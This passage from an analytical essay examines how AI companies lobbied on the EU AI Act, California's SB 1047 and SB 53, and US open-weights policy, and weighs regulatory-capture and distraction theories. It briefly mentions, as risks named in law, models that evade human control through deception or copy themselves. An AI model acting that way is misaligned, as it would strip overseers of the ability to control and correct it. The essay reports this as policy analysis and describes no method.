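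Meta filed policies for the summit too, but its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, compared the discussion of AI's dangers to a "moral panic", according to the Future of Life Institute. Altman also sounded more optimistic by then. *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* quotes him as saying, shortly before OpenAI's board dismissed him that November, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." This does not contradict his signing the extinction statement in May, since someone can think extinction unlikely and still want governments to guard against it, but his emphasis had shifted from the risk to the likely good outcome.

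### Open model weights in 2024

Biden's executive order also required the government to study models whose weights anyone can download. It used the term "dual-use foundation models" for the most powerful ones, including models that could evade human control through deception. In February 2024, NTIA asked for comments on the subject by 27 March. Its question therefore included loss of control, which it had not in 2023.

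Google and Microsoft both gave moderate answers. Google (2024) argued that "open" and "closed" lie on a spectrum, because a developer can give people different degrees of access to different parts of a system. On this view, whether to release something depends on its particular benefits and risks. Google cited its own Gemma models as an example. It had released their weights the month before but withheld those of Gemini, its leading model, so it had a stake in both kinds of release.

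Writing for Microsoft, Crampton (2024) asked that policies such as export controls leave room for international research. She also wanted the government to build its own ability to evaluate AI risks, which she thought the public sector was uniquely placed to coordinate. This was a milder proposal than the licensing regime Microsoft had backed the previous July. Licensing is also hard to apply to open weights, because revoking a licence does not recall copies already downloaded.

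In July 2024, NTIA published its conclusion that the government should not restrict open weights for the time being, but should collect evidence so that it could act if the risks grew.

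## What companies said when binding laws were drafted

Companies' comments to NTIA committed them to nothing, and they could not be fined for breaking their White House promises. In the same years, legislators drafted two laws that carried penalties, the European Union's AI Act and California's bill SB 1047. Two weeks before California's legislature voted, Lovely (2024) wrote in *The Nation* that AI's top industrialists say they want regulation "until someone tries to regulate them".

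Separating two kinds of objection helps test that accusation. A company that tells legislators the danger is not real contradicts any public warning it has given. But a company can accept the danger and still object to the law's methods, its cost or the level of government passing it, and these objections alone do not contradict a warning.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft mainly regulated uses of AI. Software that screened job applicants, for example, would count as "high risk", and a company would have to document it, make its workings traceable and arrange for people to oversee it. General-purpose models fit this scheme badly, because the same model can write a birthday poem and rank job applicants. Legislators had to decide whether the strict duties should fall on the company that makes a model or the company that uses it for a high-risk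 purpose.

*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) shows what OpenAI wanted, using documents that Time magazine obtained through freedom of information requests. Three OpenAI employees met European Commission officials in June 2022, and in September the company sent officials a seven-page paper. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI wrote, though it conceded that people could use the model's capabilities in high-risk ways.

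One proposed amendment would have made a system high-risk if it produced text or images that could pass for authentic human work. OpenAI asked for its deletion, preferring to rely on a duty to label AI output. It wanted to exempt minor uses in hiring and education, such as drafting a job description or exam questions for a person to check. The company also asked to be allowed to update a system for safety reasons without waiting for a long official assessment. Even a company that feared its own models could make this last request in good faith, because a slow review would leave a known fault in use.

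Google and Microsoft argued that the strictest duties belonged to companies that deliberately apply AI to a high-risk use. This position has some merit, because a bank knows that it is using a model to judge loan applicants and the model's developer may not know. But the bank can't retrain the model or stop a stranger from using it to plan an attack. Their proposal would also have moved legal costs from some of the world's largest companies to their customers.

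The version of the AI Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, and it left out the amendment that OpenAI opposed. It gave developers of powerful general models a shorter list of duties, including risk assessments and disclosure of copyrighted training material. OpenAI told Time that it had supported this separate category. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group. The documents don't show how much OpenAI's request contributed, and Google and Microsoft had also lobbied to lighten the burden on developers.

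OpenAI's position in Brussels is fairly easy to reconcile with its warnings. A month before sending the paper, it had written that unaligned AGI could pose "substantial risks to humanity", but GPT-3 was far from AGI, and the Act's high-risk category mostly covered present harms. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, made the stronger criticism that OpenAI called its approach to reducing risk "industry-leading" but refused as soon as anyone proposed making such measures a legal minimum.

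In May 2023, Altman asked the US Senate to introduce licensing for AI. That same month, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the EU's AI Act. He later said the company had no plans to leave.

The final Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties on general-purpose models apply from a year later. Developers of these models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If training uses more than 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

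Google and Microsoft therefore did not get a law that left all the duties to their customers. Legislators also added loss of control to a law that had at first dealt with uses of AI such as hiring. The preamble's examples of systemic risk include models that copy themselves and difficulty controlling systems that depart from human intent.

### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. Anthropic had suggested the same computing threshold to NTIA the year before. The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm", which it defined as any of the following:

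- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- harm on that scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it
- other grave harms of comparable severity

The model had to cause the harm or materially enable it, and harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count. The definition covered misuse and loss of control. It did not mention extinction, so a legislator could vote for the bill without believing that AI might end humanity.

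Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, build the means to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for critical harm and when it would shut the model down. The developer would have been barred from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would have needed an outside audit every year from 2026 and would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the escape of a model's weights.

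If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30% for a repeat offence. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the first penalty could reach $10 million. That is a modest sum for Google, but the state could also sue for damages and ask a court to order a company to stop.

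Under the bill, a developer could have trained or released a model without the state's permission, but it would have had to make its own assessment and be held accountable for it afterwards. In that respect, the bill was milder than the licensing Altman had proposed to the Senate.

### Anthropic's two letters

On 23 July 2024 Anthropic (2024) told the California Assembly's appropriations committee that it did not support the bill in its current form, though it fully accepted its premise. It wrote that models were mostly not yet capable of causing a catastrophe, but that there was "a strong likelihood that they will be in the near future", through misuse or by acting destructively on their own. It also wrote that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage these risks.

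Anthropic objected mainly to how the bill would regulate developers. At that stage the bill would have let the state sue a developer whose precautions fell short of "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe, even if no harm had occurred. A new agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have issued guidance. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its leaders had spent months drafting its scaling policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. Anthropic said that officials who had never built a frontier model might write the wrong practices into law.

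Anthropic proposed relying on deterrence. Developers would have to publish a protocol of their own design and be truthful about whether they followed it. If a defect in the protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability, even if somebody else had misused the model. Anthropic gave the example of a terrorist who uses a laptop to plan an attack. It said courts would not blame the laptop's manufacturer, which has no realistic way to prevent this, but an AI developer can in principle train its system to refuse. Google and Microsoft had argued nearly the opposite in Brussels.

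Deterrence is weakest against the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it has. Anthropic later told investors that an AI catastrophe might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover. Its proposal let the state step in before a catastrophe, but only if officials could tell that one was imminent.

Legislators adopted several of Anthropic's requests in August:

| Anthropic's request | The bill as passed |
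|---|---|
| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division | Yes, but an existing agency received some of its powers, along with a new nine-member board |
| Stop most enforcement where no harm has occurred | Partly: the main penalties required harm or an imminent threat, but the state could still seek court orders |
| Consider the quality of a company's protocol when judging whether it took reasonable care | Yes |
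| Drop rules on uniform pricing | Yes |
| Drop identity checks on large customers of computing centres | No |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | No, the limit stayed at 72 hours |
| Protect only direct employees as whistleblowers | No, the bill also covered contractors |

The campaign group Consumer Watchdog complained in *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* that the process had left the bills with "a little less teeth". Anthropic judged the result to be about halfway between the original and its own version.

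In a second letter, dated 21 August, Dario Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though Anthropic was not certain of this (Anthropic, 2024). The company still disliked the state's power to seek court orders before any harm had occurred, and it thought the auditing rules were ambiguous. Amodei did not directly ask Newsom to sign the bill. The specific dangers he named were all forms of misuse, although the July letter had also mentioned autonomous systems.

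The letters are moderately good evidence that Anthropic meant its warnings, since it was willing to accept a law that would bind it when larger competitors were not. But it had already won many of the changes it wanted to the bill. It also had a safety protocol, so complying would have been easier for it than for a company without one.

### OpenAI, Google, Meta and Musk

OpenAI publicly opposed the bill on the same day that Amodei wrote to Newsom. In a letter to Wiener signed by its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, OpenAI (2024) supported the aim of developing and deploying frontier systems safely and did not dispute that they could be dangerous, but objected that the bill was a state law. It argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks were matters of national security and that federal agencies had the expertise to handle them. It also argued that a patchwork of state laws would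 slow innovation, and that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave California.

According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), Wiener replied that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". That is nearly right, since the letter mentioned the safety protocols and the new board only to argue that a state should not be in charge of them. Wiener had already told an audience of start-up founders that technology companies also predicted an exodus over California's 2018 privacy law, and that it did not happen.

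OpenAI also said it shared the concerns of Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California. Lofgren had gone further than OpenAI, writing that the bill seemed "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" while largely ignoring harms such as discrimination and misinformation. The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2024), quoted that passage, but OpenAI quoted only her economic arguments. OpenAI didn't deny the danger, but it cited with approval a letter in which she played down the risks it had warned about a year earlier.

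Google objected on business grounds, telling lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment" (The Markup, *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, 2024). That forecast can be true whether or not AI is dangerous. Google DeepMind had published its own safety framework in May, so having a safety protocol would not have been new to Google, though facing legal penalties over it would have been.

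Zuckerberg and LeCun had both dismissed fears of an AI takeover, but Meta's privacy executive Rob Sherman told Wiener in June that the company shared the goal of safe development. Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes his objection that the bill was "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", because nobody had agreed on tests of the kind it required. Anthropic made much the same point a month later. Sherman also said that the bill placed unrealistic obligations on open-source developers.

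Meta had more at stake here than its rivals. Critics quoted in Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* worried that liability would discourage it from releasing model weights. The final bill required a developer to shut down only the copies it controlled, which addressed part of this concern. But the developer also had to take reasonable care that modified copies, including those with their safeguards removed, would not enable critical harm, and Meta can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

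The plainest denial came from NetChoice, a trade association whose members included Google and Meta. Its *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) called the harms "entirely theoretical" and noted that nobody had yet misused a general-purpose model to cause mass casualties. That was true, but a law meant to prevent the first such event has to be passed before it happens. As in 2016, a trade group took a harder line than its members did under their own names.

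Elon Musk broke with the other large developers on 26 August, when he wrote on X that it was a tough call but California should probably pass SB 1047. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, written from the supporters' side, counts his company xAI as a backer. xAI was building one of the world's largest computing clusters, so it could expect the law to apply to its models. Musk's support was consistent with his decade of warnings about AI, though he was also suing OpenAI at the time and may not have minded a law that constrained it.

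### The veto

Both houses passed the bill in late August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". He disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve and with those who thought California had no role in regulating threats to national security. The veto was the result NetChoice and OpenAI wanted, but Newsom rejected NetChoice's denial and OpenAI's main argument.

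Newsom himself objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, that the bill might give the public a false sense of security, and that a large model would face strict standards even for the most basic tasks. Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which all promote open-source AI, had told Wiener that the computing thresholds would become obsolete, according to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*.

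These complaints conflict, because a law that covered small dangerous models would reach many more developers, and most opponents had complained that the bill as written would hurt start-ups. Newsom also wanted the law to consider whether a company uses AI in a high-risk setting, as the first draft of the EU Act had done. That approach could miss a model that helps someone make a pathogen at home, as could Google's 2023 proposal to leave AI to each industry's regulator.

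*Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* says that Newsom gave in to political and industry pressure. His veto message doesn't settle whether he did, since a governor who had given in would be unlikely to admit it there.

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener that Anthropic had endorsed. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents, as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) summarises. These requirements resemble the part of Anthropic's 2024 proposal on publication and honesty. SB 53 omits SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

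### When opposition contradicts a warning

People who believe AI might kill millions can still have good reasons to oppose a particular bill. They may expect its tests to miss the danger, or think it will push development to places with weaker rules. Amodei gave another reason in August. He feared that burdensome or illogical rules would discredit the effort to regulate catastrophic risk, and he called that outcome one of the worst things that could happen to the field.

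A company that opposed a bill would contradict its public warnings about AI if it told legislators that the danger was imaginary. None of the developers is known to have done this in its own name over SB 1047. Opposing a bill would also be hard to reconcile with those warnings if the company's objections applied to every binding rule. Showing that would require the company's record on several proposals, not just a single letter.

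OpenAI's record is the most doubtful. If it opposed SB 1047 only because it was a state law, it should have wanted similar duties from Congress. The federal bills it endorsed in its letter would have supported the new US AI Safety Institute, widened access to research computing and funded AI education. None would have stopped a developer from releasing a dangerous model. OpenAI also did not repeat Altman's request for licences in the letter.

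Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally handle the matter, but he had no confidence that it would act. Waiting for Congress is also riskier if superintelligence might arrive within the decade, as OpenAI had said in 2023. Amodei accepted that national security might in theory be best left to the federal government, but he supported a state law because he expected serious misuse to become possible within one to three years.

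OpenAI could still have believed that conflicting state laws would do more harm than delay would. California has no intelligence service and little expertise in weapons. The letter shows only that OpenAI's fear of catastrophe did not outweigh its other concerns about the bill, not that it disbelieved its own warnings. Altman's public tone had also changed. In September, while Newsom was considering the bill, Altman published an essay, "The Intelligence Age", in which the only downside he specified was disruption to the labour market.

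### After 2024

In early 2025 the Trump administration asked for comments on its planned AI Action Plan. OpenAI and Google both wanted federal policy to override state rules on advanced AI. OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the government and stressed competition with China, while Google complained that policymakers had paid too much attention to AI's risks. Anthropic asked the government to test models for threats to national security, and expected extremely capable systems by late 2026 or early 2027. That May, Altman told the Senate that requiring government approval would be "disastrous". He was addressing the federal government, so OpenAI's objection to state laws can't explain his position. In November 2025 OpenAI still said it treated the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic" and that research could inform a decision on whether the whole field should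 slow down, as the Future of Life Institute records.

Meanwhile, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported in July 2026 that outside reviewers had found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakening or dropping earlier promises to pause at set danger thresholds. On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The proposal revived Altman's 2023 idea of a capability threshold, but as an agreement among companies instead of a government licence. Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic four days later in *Measuring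 model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Like Anthropic's letter of July 2024, his reply objected to the method but not the premise. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning.

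## Whether firms sought favourable regulation

When OpenAI asked the US Senate for a licensing system in May 2023, some people in the industry concluded that it was warning of disaster to shut out competitors. Critics in AI ethics, a field that studies bias, surveillance and other present harms, suspected that companies wanted to draw legislators' attention away from those harms. Other scholars argued that safety language let companies define the problem and present themselves as the right people to manage it.

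People often describe all of these accusations as regulatory capture, but they imply different behaviour. A company needs strict rules if it wants a barrier against rivals, but weak ones if it wants to distract legislators or supervise itself.

### How an industry acquires its regulation

The economist George Stigler gave capture theory its classic form in 1971. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) quotes his conclusion that industries as a rule acquire their regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for" their benefit. Stigler started from the idea that a government can do things for a company that it can't do for itself, such as keeping new competitors out of its market. Suppose that each year such a rule is worth $100 million to one company and costs each of 100 million customers $1. The company will pay lobbyists and lawyers to get the rule, but hardly any customers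 will write a letter to oppose it.

Dickinson adds that officials know less about new technology than the companies do, so they ask the companies for help. The companies then recommend their own habits as "best practices", which rivals with less money or different systems struggle to adopt. His example is California's privacy law of 2018. A property developer had paid for a ballot initiative on privacy, and legislators rushed to pass their own law to head it off, using language that came partly from lobbyists. Industry groups tried to soften the law rather than block it, and large firms could absorb the cost of complying more easily than small ones.

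Dickinson opposes most laws about particular technologies, though he accepts that this privacy law gave people new rights. His example counts against the view that AI companies spread fear to obtain regulation, because the pressure for the law came from outside the industry and the companies only had to shape the result. Stigler's theory allows for an industry asking for regulation, but a company that frightens the public to get a law has to be confident that it can control what the law says.

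### Licences as a barrier to rivals

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team and now invests in AI start-ups, told the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023 that some large technology companies were creating fear that AI would cause human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. He said lobbyists used this fear to argue for damaging laws. A university group that gives its model away, for example, could struggle to comply with such laws because it has no sales revenue to pay for compliance and can't guarantee to a regulator how other people will use the copies.

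The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a fuller version of this argument in his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World". He borrowed the phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" from the economist Bruce Yandle, who had used it to explain American restrictions on selling alcohol. Baptists supported the restrictions because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers did so because they sold alcohol illegally and wanted no legal competition. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if the government approved a few AI suppliers and kept out start-ups and open-source projects. He thought the bootleggers usually win, and gave the example of the banking reforms after 2008, which he said left the biggest banks bigger.

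Andreessen's argument allows that some people who warn of extinction are sincere. In his account, sincere people create the demand for a law, and companies shape its details to their advantage. If Altman and Amodei mean what they say, that counts against calling them bootleggers, but a law they inspired could still protect their companies.

That October, Yann LeCun of Meta accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying to capture AI regulation. Meta gave its models away and Andreessen's firm invested in AI start-ups, so both men had something to lose from licensing. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, cites both men among those whose accusations of capture seem to serve their own interests. *Reverse regulatory capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the tactic of alleging capture in order to oppose regulation. The accusation may still be true,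 and it can be checked against what companies did.

In *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* (December 2024), Lovely reasoned that if talk of extinction served Big Tech, its leaders should have been the most vocal about it. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were then technology firms, and those nine had accounted for half of the growth in the S&P 500 share index over the previous two years. Musk was the only current head of one of these nine firms to say explicitly that AI threatened humanity's existence, and most of the others dismissed the idea or avoided it. In April 2024, for example, Andy Jassy of Amazon told shareholders that the benefits of AI "will astound us all" and did not mention extinction.

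The companies with most to gain from a barrier to new developers were those selling access to leading models, above all OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI and Anthropic also talked about extinction more than almost anyone. Most of the other companies would not have benefited from a barrier. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to anyone who trains a model, so it would lose customers if a law reduced the number of developers.

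A reader commenting on Lovely's article made the related suggestion that executives took different sides because their companies had different market strategies. The reader quoted "Open (For Business)", a 2023 paper on the politics of open AI. It observes that GitHub, which Microsoft owns, argued against regulating open-source AI, while OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested, argued that models above a certain threshold should not be open. Microsoft could profit from both positions. The reader's explanation may well be right, but it doesn't predict much, because either position would have counted as evidence for it.

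The narrower theory predicts that developers of leading models would want licences. OpenAI and Microsoft did, but Google opposed a new AI agency, and Anthropic asked for registration and testing. Microsoft's proposal looks the most self-serving, because it would have confined AI for critical infrastructure to licensed data centres, and Microsoft rents out data centres. Yet Microsoft did little to frighten people into accepting the proposal, and its chief executive dismissed worries about AGI weeks later.

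Some companies that warned of catastrophe also backed rules that would bind themselves. OpenAI supported licensing in 2023, and Anthropic cautiously supported the amended SB 1047 in 2024. This support is limited evidence of good faith, because a rule can burden the company that backs it and burden its rivals more. The exemptions are more informative. Altman wanted to spare start-ups, and SB 1047 applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so neither proposal would have done much to keep small developers out of the market.

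In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) gives a reason to distrust such exemptions: a threshold that catches only the most advanced models today will catch many more later, because computing gets cheaper and developers find more efficient methods. Smaller firms that can't comply will eventually cross it. This is a serious objection to a fixed threshold based only on computing operations, but it is weaker against SB 1047, whose cost condition would generally have exempted developers with small budgets, however capable their models became.

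The barrier theory is hardest to reconcile with the fight over SB 1047. Ng, LeCun and Andreessen's firm opposed the bill, and so did OpenAI and Google, which they had accused of using fear to obtain regulation. OpenAI might still have wanted a federal licensing system, which it could influence more easily than a Californian law, but by May 2025 Altman opposed requiring federal approval too.

### What policy experts thought companies wanted

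Wei and colleagues define capture more broadly than Stigler's followers usually do. They include any policy outcome that harms the public interest and results from industry influence, so a law that is too weak counts as much as one that keeps out competitors. A bad law that no company influenced isn't capture, and neither is lobbying that fails or that improves a law.

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts from government, universities, think tanks and campaign groups, mostly in the United States. They showed each expert a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. The table gives the number of interviews in which experts called each one important.

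| Channel | How it works | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and panels | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding researchers or supplying the computing power they need | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts about models, or sharing only favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | Benefiting from officials' deference to engineers and famous executives | 7 |
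| Media capture | Influencing news coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Political money, speaking invitations and similar favours | 4 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more material than they can assess | 1 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delaying the work of standards bodies | 1 |

Most of the experts feared that companies would obtain weak rules or none. Only three discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted it was happening. One said that AI developers had not yet successfully commercialised their products, so they weren't trying to protect a market position through regulation. An economist said that the idea of regulatory barriers "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs", presumably because the cost already keeps small firms out.

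The economist's point is a good answer to the claim that OpenAI feared a start-up training its own leading model, but a poor answer to Ng's concern about open-source AI. A start-up can download a model that Meta spent heavily to train and build a product on it for very little money. A law that stopped Meta from releasing models would therefore protect OpenAI from competitors that don't need to spend a billion dollars.

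A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors have to match it while they spend nothing extra. This would explain why a company might support mild rules and oppose strict ones, and the company wouldn't need to exaggerate any danger.

Wei and colleagues report that, in the experts' accounts of agenda-setting, companies told officials that regulation would make the United States lose an arms race with China, presented safety as being in conflict with innovation, and defended open-source AI as a source of economic growth. These accounts don't fit the claim that companies lobbied by raising fears of extinction. Companies that supported regulation in public were often much less supportive in private, and trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI.

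The counts from Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews show what well-placed people noticed, which may differ from what changed officials' minds. The researchers contacted nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, so the companies' own account is missing. Most interviewees did not think that companies had captured American AI policy by early 2024. Two years later, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) took a much darker view in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, calling the industry's control of narrative and regulation a significant threat to the rule of law.

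### Distant danger and present harms

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial telling people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, also quotes its complaint that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The editors thought such talk suited technology companies. Legislatures have limited time for hearings, and discussing machines that don't exist yet leaves less of it for software that wrongly rejects job applicants. A company that sells such software might therefore prefer hearings about future machines.

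OpenAI had given these critics some evidence a month earlier, when it warned against diluting attention to superintelligence. But that November, Meta's Nick Clegg also complained that speculative predictions could crowd out more immediate problems. If talk of extinction was a useful distraction for technology companies, Meta had more reason than most to encourage it, because it had more to fear from regulation of present harms.

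The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested part of the distraction claim on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000, 3,000 and 4,800 people. Half of the participants in the second experiment lived in Britain, and everyone else lived in the United States. Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of *The New York Times* so that the texts would differ only in content.

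Participants in the first experiment then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. The researchers realised that this question mixed up how likely an outcome was with how bad it would be, so they asked about likelihood and impact separately in the second experiment and asked all three questions in the third.

Reading about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing it, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Its effect on concern about immediate harms was less clear:

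- In the first experiment, people who had read about existential risk also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points out of five. The third experiment found a smaller rise that could easily have been chance once the researchers allowed for the number of tests they had run.
- In the second experiment, the same reading lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This is what the critics would predict, and it only just missed the usual standard for statistical significance after the same correction.
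- In the larger third experiment, the estimated effect on impact was a rise of 0.11 points, which was indistinguishable from zero.

In all the groups, people thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Hoes and Gilardi report no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a fair summary and more careful than their title. The figures for the third experiment imply a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points, so the rated impact of immediate harms could have fallen by up to about 0.2 points. That would be a small effect, but participants saw only a few headlines, far less than a year of news coverage.

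The experiments are weak evidence about legislators. A survey respondent can rate every danger as serious, while a committee has to choose which bill to advance. Legislators also meet lobbyists, depend on staff and respond to party leaders. Even if no voter became less worried about bias, talk of extinction could still have led legislators to give a bias bill lower priority. Testing this would require records of how committees used their time, or an experiment in which legislative staff had to choose between bills.

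Policymakers varied in how far they focused on distant dangers rather than present harms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered dangerous models as well as discrimination, privacy, fraud and jobs. Legislators added loss of control to the EU's AI Act without removing its rules on hiring software. The British summit that November concentrated on the most advanced models, and its organisers said that other bodies were better placed to handle present harms. In the Senate, Blumenthal misread Altman's 2015 warning of a distant danger as a warning about jobs, a nearer one.

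Companies can also avoid scrutiny of their current business without mentioning extinction, by steering attention from one present harm to another. An AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues that firms treated demographic diversity in generated text and images as the "holy grail" of AI ethics, and that too much focus on such output let military, police and surveillance uses go ignored.

A company that wants fewer rules may even do better without warnings of extinction, because it can argue directly that rules slow innovation. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, written by critics of the industry, describes a "swift and aggressive narrative attack" of that kind and a complete reversal of the federal government's position. A cynical company might still like extinction as a subject if it doesn't mobilise the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025)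 argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have failed to produce sustained public pressure for AI governance, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found support for the view that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health.

### Who gets to define safety

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) examines the tools that companies offer as evidence of safety. It draws on the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 study of file-sharing programs such as Napster, which distinguished between writing software to reduce a law's burden and trying to change the law. File-sharing developers avoided copyright law by designing programs that were hard for it to reach, while Wu thought companies tried to change laws mainly by lobbying. Yew and Judge argue that AI companies now also use technical safety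 work to try to change the law.

Yew and Judge's main example is the testing behind policies such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in which a company promises safeguards that depend on the results. Companies call the tests rigorous, which suggests that officials can rely on the promise. They also call the science behind the tests "nascent", which suggests that it is too early for a detailed law. OpenAI used the word in a 2023 reply to a government request for comments, and Amodei told California's governor in 2024 that this was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Companies then help pay for more evaluation research, which strengthens their claim to rigour. Yew and Judge compare the process to backburning, in which firefighters burn a strip of land to deprive a larger fire of fuel.

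They don't claim that the tests are useless or that anyone is acting in bad faith. That restraint makes the argument more convincing, but also harder to use to explain the companies' motives. The science of evaluation was new in 2023, and an honest company would have said so. OpenAI also supported licences that year, and Amodei's letter cautiously backed a binding law. The claim that it is too early to regulate becomes suspicious when a company never says what would have to change first.

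Yew and Judge also show that companies could resist regulation without warning of any danger. In 2021 Google asked the EU to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, arguing that it was important to innovation, and the final Act exempts much of it. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, asked for similar exceptions to SB 1047. If companies can use both openness and caution to argue against regulation, a wish to avoid regulation can't by itself explain why OpenAI chose to sound alarmed and Meta did not.

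*What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) examines how companies establish themselves as the people to trust. The researchers searched the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and collected 75 documents by July 2025. More than half were updates on matters such as policies and committees, and most of the rest were opinion pieces. The researchers used critical discourse analysis, a close-reading method that looks for ways language creates and protects power. Two of them developed a list of themes using sample documents, and one applied it to the whole set.

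They found that the companies readily divided responsibility among themselves, users and governments, but seldom said who would be accountable for actual harm. The companies also presented building AI as a qualification for governing it. In its charter, for example, OpenAI says it must be at the cutting edge because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". Anthropic and OpenAI named the distinguished outsiders who sat on or advised their oversight bodies. All three companies asked for collaboration, while Anthropic wanted any regulation to be "surgical" and Google wanted governments to be cautious about changing liability law.

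These readings are perceptive, but the method makes it hard for a company to avoid appearing to seek authority. Google wrote in 2019 that letting companies alone set the rules for some uses of AI would be undemocratic. De and colleagues interpret this as a way of reinforcing Google's authority over everything else. They have a point, since Google also recommended self-regulation for the vast majority of cases. Still, if claiming authority and disclaiming it both count as building it, it is hard to say what a company without such ambitions would write. The comparisons with nuclear power and aviation that they found in Anthropic's documents could also be read as accepting government oversight, because governments license reactors and aircraft.

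De and colleagues acknowledge that their readings can't be generalised and that studying how audiences respond would require other methods. They also pooled documents from different years, so they can't show whether the companies claimed more authority as their warnings grew starker.

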